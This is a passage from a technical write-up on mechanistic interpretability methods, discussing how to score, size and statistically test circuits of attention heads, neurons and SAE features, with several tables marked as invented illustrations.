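The simplest checks compare altered activations with natural ones from the same layer and token position. The norm ratio is the length of the altered activation divided by the length of the original, and cosine similarity measures the angle between them. A researcher can also measure the distance from each altered activation to the nearest natural one, and compare it with the same distance for natural activations held out of the reference set. In a circuit test, the researcher sets the values of the ablated units, so the activations to check are those of units that still compute their own. These are the circuit's units and any others left running, such as the attention heads in a test of MLP neurons.

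A control position helps show whether drift of a given size is enough to cause an effect. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used one in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, which studies how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. They suspected that the model stores its confidence at the line break just after the answer. To test this, they replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which pushed the stated confidence down to the lowest class. They then restored the clean activation at one position in one layer. In layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered −1.4%.

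The table gives their drift measurements at that layer. The last row shows the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile for pairs of natural activations.

| Comparison | Cosine, line break | Cosine, next token | Norm ratio, line break | Norm ratio, next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted and clean | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mean and clean | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Strongly steered and clean | 0.992–0.994 | 0.993–0.995 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.91–1.10 |
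| Natural pairs | 0.998–1.000 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.90–1.10 | 0.90–1.11 |

Kumaran and colleagues reject general disruption as the explanation because the drift was similar at both positions but only one had an effect. That is reasonable, but their numbers don't fully support their description of all the shifts as well within the natural range. Strong steering (adding a large multiple of a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction) gave cosines below the natural 5th percentile at both positions.

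The corrupted-and-clean row also measures something other than the patched state. The restored activation is a clean one, so it is natural by itself. But the model never has that activation surrounded by corrupted tokens, and comparing single positions can't detect this combination.

Cosine similarity is not very sensitive here either. A value of 0.998 is an angle of only 3.6 degrees, so natural activations at the line break all point in nearly the same direction, presumably because they share a large constant part. A mean can therefore easily look normal. Kumaran and colleagues say that averaging high-confidence and low-confidence activations does not produce a representation of medium confidence, even though the mean in their table has a cosine of 0.999 and a norm ratio of 0.995. Subtracting the shared mean before computing the cosine would be a stricter check, but it can't be applied to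 the mean itself.

A control position also cannot rule out a hidden pathway. If later layers hardly use the token after the line break, changing it will have little effect however large the drift is. The line break could still affect the output through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Distance checks cannot rule this out either, as the planted pathways showed, and they also flag changes that do not affect later layers.

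Kumaran and colleagues ran another control that would work well for circuits. They swapped in line-break activations from other questions with the same level of confidence to measure how much an activation from any other question disrupts the model. Swaps between high-confidence and low-confidence questions shifted the rating more than these same-confidence swaps did, and in the expected direction.

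For subject-verb agreement, the equivalent test is to replace everything outside the circuit with activations from another sentence whose subject has the same number. The correct verb stays the same, so any fall in the logit difference comes from losing information about particular words or from mixing two sentences. Swapping only whole blocks and heads estimates the loss without mixing inside a component. If the logit difference falls by 0.3 with that swap and by 1.1 with the same swap around a neuron circuit, up to 0.8 of the neuron circuit's shortfall may come from mixed states within components. Running the swap around feature circuits would show whether the test penalizes neuron or feature circuits more.

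## Scoring the circuits and testing whether their ranking holds

After the ablated runs, a researcher has a logit difference on every test sentence for the full model, the empty circuit and each circuit under comparison. To rank heads, neurons and features from these numbers, the researcher must still decide how to average over sentences, how to count a circuit's size and which sizes to compare. Even the decisions that need no further runs of the model can change which of the three ranks first.

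### Averaging before or after dividing

Suppose the empty circuit scores 0 on two sentences, where the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 and a circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences and then dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Neither percentage shows that the circuit differs from the full model by 1 on both sentences.

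The table adds two invented circuits for which the order of the steps decides the winner.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 1 | | |
| Circuit described above | 3 | 2 | 100% | 137.5% |
| Neuron circuit | 2.8 | 0.9 | 74% | 80% |
| Feature circuit | 3.8 | 0.4 | 84% | 67.5% |

Features beat neurons on the ratio of means and lose on the mean of ratios. If Mⱼ is the full model's logit difference on sentence j and Cⱼ is the circuit's, then

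ΣCⱼ / ΣMⱼ = Σ Mⱼ (Cⱼ / Mⱼ) / ΣMⱼ

so the ratio of means is a weighted average of the ratios, in which sentence 1 counts four times as much as sentence 2.

Marks and colleagues' definition of faithfulness averages the scores before taking the ratio, which is usually safer because the ratio for a single sentence can be very large when the full model barely prefers the right verb. If the full model scores 0.1 and the circuit scores 0.6, the ratio is 600%, and one such sentence raises the mean of 100 ratios by five percentage points if the others are all at 100%. Ratios for single sentences are still worth plotting because they show the kind of spread across prompts that Miller and colleagues found. The average absolute gap between circuit and model is a useful additional score, and it is 1.0 for the circuit described above, 0.65 for the neurons and 0.4 for the features.

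Averaging over tasks raises the same issue. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues pass each task's score through a sigmoid before averaging, so that no single task dominates the ranking of methods. Suppose one method scores 3.2 and 0.5 on two tasks and another scores 1.7 on both. The plain averages are 1.85 and 1.7, but after the sigmoid they are 0.79 and 0.85, so the order reverses. Counting wins can also give a different impression from averaging. Arora and colleagues report that relevance patching had the best distance score on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two, but its average was the same as that of plain attribution patching.

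Pooling results from several models can be misleading. Makou and colleagues studied circuits in five Pythia models and compared each circuit's size with the share of its connections that also appeared in the circuits for all other input conditions. The correlation was 0.96 across the pooled circuits but averaged 0.01 within individual models. A comparison of neuron, attention-head and feature circuits should therefore give the result for each model before any average.

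### Four ways to count size

Whether features give smaller circuits depends on how size is measured. For example, three hypothetical circuits in pythia-1b each have a faithfulness of 0.8. The first contains 6 attention heads and 2 MLP blocks, the second contains 100 MLP activation neurons, and the third contains 90 SAE features of MLP outputs. These features come from six layers, and each layer's SAE has 32,768 features.

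| Measure | Heads and blocks | Neurons | Features | Smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node count | 8 | 100 | 90 | Heads, features, neurons |
| Share of available units | 5.6% | 0.076% | 0.017% | Features, neurons, heads |
| Weights needed to compute the units | 79.7 million | 0.41 million | 201.7 million | Neurons, heads, features |
| Bits needed to name the units | 42 | 1,175 | 1,251 | Heads, neurons, features |

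Each measure ranks the circuits differently. Node count favours large units, since one MLP block counts the same as one of its 8,192 neurons. The share of available units corrects for that but favours large dictionaries. Doubling the number of features in each SAE would halve the feature circuit's share even if the circuit still consisted of the same 90 features with the same effects.

The weight count includes every weight needed to compute the chosen units from the residual stream. A neuron needs one row of weights to read from the stream and one column to write to it, a total of 4,096 weights in this model. A feature of an MLP output depends on the whole block, so the feature circuit needs all the weights of six MLP blocks, plus the features' own weights in the SAE. Counting only the SAE weights would give 0.37 million and rank the feature circuit first.

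The last row is the simplest form of description length. Naming k units out of N takes log₂ of the number of possible selections, in bits, which is large for features because the dictionary is so large. But this covers only which units are in the circuit, and an explanation must also cover what they do. If describing a neuron's role took 60 bits and a feature's took 40, the totals would be 7,175 bits for the neurons and 4,851 for the features. The 60 and 40 are guesses, and there is no agreed way to measure them, but they matter for the choice of level because the usual argument for features is that people can understand them more easily.

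Mueller and colleagues use one scale for circuits of different units, the weighted edge count:

|C| = Σ over connections (u, v) in C of (coordinates of u in the circuit / all coordinates of u)

Including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections. If an MLP block has 20 outgoing connections and 1,000 output coordinates, keeping 50 of the coordinates counts as 20 × 0.05 = 1 connection. Dividing a circuit's connection count by the total gives its size as a percentage.

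This makes coarse and fine circuits comparable, but it also partly determines which ones score better. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits of nodes did poorly against circuits of connections, and suggest that this is because every node brings many connections with it. Extending the scale to SAE features would also bring back the problem with shares, because the denominator would be the size of the dictionary.

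### Scoring nodes or connections

Suppose a circuit's only connection from head A goes to head B. Edge-level scoring passes A's clean activation only to B. Source-level scoring, as Makou and colleagues call it, passes it to every later unit, including those to which A has no connection in the circuit.

On their copying task, Makou and colleagues scored the cores, the sets of connections that appeared in the circuits for all five input conditions, at both the edge level and the source level. Across the five models, the cores' accuracies ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 at the edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at the source level. The gap was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, so a core that almost completely failed at the edge level could look nearly faithful at the source level. Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scoring as the main measure.

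The difference can also go the other way. When Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit, ablating connections gave higher scores than ablating whole heads. Either way, the choice between nodes and connections can put one level at a disadvantage. Neuron and feature circuits are often lists of nodes, whose scores include the effects of everything their units send onward, while automatic searches over heads and MLP blocks often return connections. A comparison should score all levels by nodes or all levels by connections.

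### Curves and integrated scores

A single cut-off can also decide the ranking. In this invented example, the two levels are tied at 200 units.

| Units kept | Neuron faithfulness | Feature faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Features are better for a rough account with 50 units, but neurons are better when faithfulness must reach 0.9, which features do not achieve even with 1,000 units. Plotting faithfulness against the number of units avoids having to choose a single circuit size or faithfulness threshold for the comparison.

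The MIB benchmark reduces each curve to two numbers. If f(Cₖ) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the model's connections, then

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining all of the model's behavior on the task, including the effects of components that hurt performance. For example, a faithfulness of 1.5 at every circuit size gives a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5, while a faithfulness of 0.5 at every size gives the same CMD but a CPR of 0.5.

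To approximate the integrals, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and join the points with straight lines. The interval between the last two sizes, 50% and 100%, covers half the range of integration, while sizes below 1% cover only a hundredth. If a circuit's faithfulness is zero at every measured size below 100%, the last line still rises from 0 to 1, giving a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. The benchmark's random circuits score close to these values.

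This weighting poorly suits disputes about small circuits. If one level reaches full faithfulness with 0.1% of the connections and another does so with 1%, their CMD scores would differ by less than 0.01, although one circuit is ten times the size of the other. Integrating over the logarithm of size would give every tenfold increase the same weight.

The best level can also depend on whether circuits are scored by CPR or CMD. The table shows an example from the benchmark, comparing circuits built from connections between components with circuits built from single output coordinates on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1.

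| Circuit | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Connections, attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Connections, integrated gradients | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Output coordinates, attribution patching | 1.69 | 0.32 |
| Output coordinates, integrated gradients | 1.87 | 0.33 |

Coordinates win clearly on CPR but lose clearly on CMD. Both columns use the same ablation, but Mueller and colleagues build the CPR circuits from the units with the highest scores and the CMD circuits from those with the largest absolute scores. The reversal therefore comes from the change of metric together with the change in how units are selected. The public test set for this task has only 50 questions. On indirect objects and arithmetic in the same model, connections win on both metrics.

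*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying a strongly negative unit. The method will add that unit early, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD.

For example, suppose four units contribute +2, +2, +1.5 and −2.5 to a full score of 3. Adding them in order of absolute size gives faithfulness values of −0.83, −0.17, 0.5 and 1. Adding the positive units first gives 0.67, 1.33, 1.83 and 1, which are closer to 1 on average even though the unit with the largest effect is added last. The objection is sound for small circuits, where a negative unit may be added before the units it opposes.

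As a compromise, one team in the shared task described by Arad and colleagues reserved a fixed proportion of the circuit for the connections with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with those whose scores were largest in absolute value. The team also resampled the training data and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. This method got some of the best CMD scores in the task, but it did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, scoring 0.45 against 0.09. Another team's methods had the strongest CPR scores.

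### When splitting units makes a circuit look minimal

A good circuit should contain nothing unnecessary. Wang and colleagues, who found the indirect-object circuit, call a circuit C minimal if every unit v in it matters in at least one situation. For each v, there must be some set K of other units in C such that removing v after K changes the score F substantially:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large

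In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván give an example in which the result of this test depends on the size of the units. Unit A does the whole task. Of the other two units, one always outputs −1 and the other always outputs +1. The model adds all three outputs. Under zero ablation, the possible circuits that contain A score as follows.

| Circuit | Score |
|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 | 1 |
| A and −1 | 0 |
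| A and +1 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 |

The full set counts as minimal because removing any one unit ruins the score, even though A alone does just as well. If a coarser description combines the −1 and +1 units into one unit that always outputs 0, removing that unit changes nothing. The full set therefore passes the minimality test only when the two units are counted separately.

A neuron circuit could pass the test for the same reason if two of its neurons cancel each other out. Mean or resample ablation would make the constant units in the example harmless, but two neurons that vary together and cancel would still cause the problem. Niels and Iván argue for testing every subset of the circuit instead of single units. This is impossible with 200 neurons, but researchers could remove groups that count as one unit at a coarser level, such as all of the circuit's neurons in one block.

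### Hypothesis tests

A faithfulness of 0.8 doesn't show by itself whether a circuit is good. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence.** After ablation of the circuit, the model's scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
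- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should change the score more than removing a useless one would. To estimate the effect of a useless connection, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its new connections.

They applied these tests to six published circuits made of connections between heads and MLP blocks.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
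|---|---|---|---|
| Two models compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Function documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

For two of the circuits found in trained models, removing 20% of the connections hardly affected how well the circuit approximated the model.

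The equivalence test counts only how often the circuit scores higher than the model, so a circuit that scores 3 higher on half the sentences and 3 lower on the rest would pass. A circuit can also pass any of the tests just because the sample is small, since each test assumes the circuit is ideal unless there is enough evidence against it. Passes and failures therefore aren't comparable between levels with different numbers of test sentences. The minimality test removes one connection at a time, so it has the weakness shown in Niels and Iván's example.

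Shi and colleagues also propose a more flexible test, which asks whether a circuit is more faithful than a chosen percentage of random circuits. Makou and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 75 circuits, which they found using five models, five input conditions and three repeated searches. They compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets.

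Outscoring a random set of connections rules out luck, but it is a weak test, because a random set may not even link the input to the output. A stricter baseline would draw random units from the same layers as the circuit. Comparing levels requires a separate baseline for each. Suppose random sets of heads and blocks reach 0.3, because each unit covers so much of the model, while random sets of features reach 0.02. Selecting the units has then added 0.5 to the score of a head circuit at 0.8, but 0.73 to that of a feature circuit at 0.75. A different level may rank highest on other properties, such as the consistency across prompts and specificity to a task that Li and Subramani measured.

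### Worst-case inputs

A circuit's average score can hide a small group of sentences on which it fails completely. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in three published circuits. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, ran the circuit on all one million pairs with resample ablation, and measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's.

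| KL divergence | Function documentation | Later year | Indirect objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.91 | 2.09 | 5.15 |
| 99th percentile | 8.03 | 4.23 | 9.25 |
| Worst pair | 12.07 | 5.31 | 14.64 |

The worst indirect-object cases often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may be dormant in most contexts and become active in romantic ones. In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted input, which had a parameter called "file" that the circuit wrongly predicted. The later-year circuit did better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

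The setup was harsher than the original because the corrupted sentence could differ in object and place as well as names. The three circuits also rank in the same order at the mean and at the extremes, so these results give no evidence that worst cases change a ranking. Worst cases could still change a ranking of circuits at different levels. A circuit that omits a rarely active feature loses almost nothing on average but may fail whenever that feature is needed, while a head circuit might keep the same information as part of a larger unit.

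Checking for this takes few sentences. The chance that the errors on 59 independent sentences all fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05, so the largest of them is an upper bound on that percentile with about 95% confidence. For tighter bounds, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a general formula. Using the sample's 99.5th percentile to bound the true 99th percentile with the same confidence takes 1,049 sentences.

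### Variation between searches

Méloux and colleagues found that running the same search on resampled data can return quite different circuits. Makou and colleagues ran each search three times, using new words from the same frequency band each time. In their smallest model, 68% to 73% of connections appeared in all three circuits, but in their largest only 21% to 27% did. Performance hardly changed when a circuit was tested on another sample from its band. Averaged within each model, circuits kept between 99.0% and 101.7% of their original accuracy.

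A circuit's score can be much more stable than its list of parts, and it can also be more stable than the circuit's size. When Makou and colleagues moved the search threshold one step up or down, circuit size changed by a factor of two or three, while their measure of how well band-specific connections worked on other bands changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. If neuron circuits are twice as large as feature circuits at a single threshold, the choice of threshold could account for the whole difference.

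Combining repeated searches by keeping the connections found in most of them raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and at least five for models with a billion or more parameters.

A result that is significant under one ablation and not under another does not show that the two ablations disagree, so it is not enough to declare a reversal. In their agreement experiment on Pythia-410m, circuits were 0.019 more accurate on the frequency band they came from than on other bands under resample ablation, a statistically significant advantage. Under zero ablation the advantage was 0.002 and not significant. A direct test of the difference between these two advantages gave a p-value of 0.22, which is also not significant.

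### A procedure for testing the ranking

These results suggest a procedure for checking whether one level really comes first.

1. Fix the units, the rule for error terms, the parts of the model that stay running and the measure of size before seeing any scores.
2. Choose several replacement values, reference distributions and patching directions, and test every combination that makes sense. Zero ablation has no reference distribution, for example, and denoising needs a corrupted run.
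3. Score each circuit twice in every setting. The circuit "as found" comes from a search under one original setting and stays the same throughout. The "rediscovered" circuit comes from a new search that uses the same setting as the test.
4. Score random circuits of the same size at each level.
5. Repeat the searches with different seeds and prompt samples, and resample the test sentences. Use the same sentences for every level, and compute an interval for the difference between levels as well as for each score.
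6. Report every setting, including those in which the order flips or remains unclear.

Step 3 separates two causes of a flip. If features lose as originally found but win when rediscovered, the original search chose units that did not suit the new test. If they lose both times, the new test itself favours neurons, at least with that search method.

The following invented table compares circuits of 200 MLP activation neurons with circuits of 200 SAE features on subject-verb agreement. Each noising test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures faithfulness, while the denoising test restores the circuit and measures the share of behaviour recovered. The top row uses the setting from the original search, so both versions of the circuit are the same there.

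| Setting | Neurons, as found | Features, as found | Neurons, rediscovered | Features, rediscovered | Features' lead when rediscovered (95% interval) | Best of 100 random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over agreement sentences, noising | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.88 | +0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) | 0.04 |
| Mean over web text, noising | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.58 | −0.12 (−0.19 to −0.05) | 0.03 |
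| Zero, noising | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 | +0.07 (0.01 to 0.13) | 0.05 |
| Partner sentence, noising | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | +0.07 (0.03 to 0.11) | 0.06 |
| Partner sentence, denoising | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.94 | +0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) | 0.07 |
| Random agreement sentence, noising | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.77 | +0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) | 0.05 |

When the circuits are scored as found, features lead in three settings and neurons in three. After rediscovery, neurons keep their lead only with means from web text. Their apparent wins under denoising and random resampling came from the choice of units, and those two settings now show no clear difference. The reversal with web-text means is more convincing, because the interval for the difference lies entirely below zero there and entirely above zero with partner sentences. The change between these two settings is 0.07 − (−0.12) = 0.19, and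 a researcher should still compute an interval for it.

With six settings, one interval may exclude zero by chance. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Shi et al. and Makou et al. both correct for multiple tests, and this procedure needs a correction too. Heads would also need their own columns and a size measure other than node count, since 200 heads and blocks is more than pythia-1b has in total.

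The compute required depends mostly on the search. Five repeats for two levels and six settings require 60 searches. Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to find their 75 circuits with ACDC, which tests connections one at a time. Gradient methods need far less compute, but at the same circuit size one of them recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. Using a gradient method to save compute could therefore produce circuits too inaccurate to be worth ranking.

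Finding no difference is informative only if the procedure would have detected a real one. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt, and after another, it had to use a memorised table. In six of the models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. The search then found circuits that differed in structure and function in all six. A comparison of levels could be checked in the same way, using one small model in which the behaviour is known to depend on single neurons and another in which it depends on directions spread over many neurons. A sound procedure should rank neurons highest in the first model and features that match those directions highest in the second.
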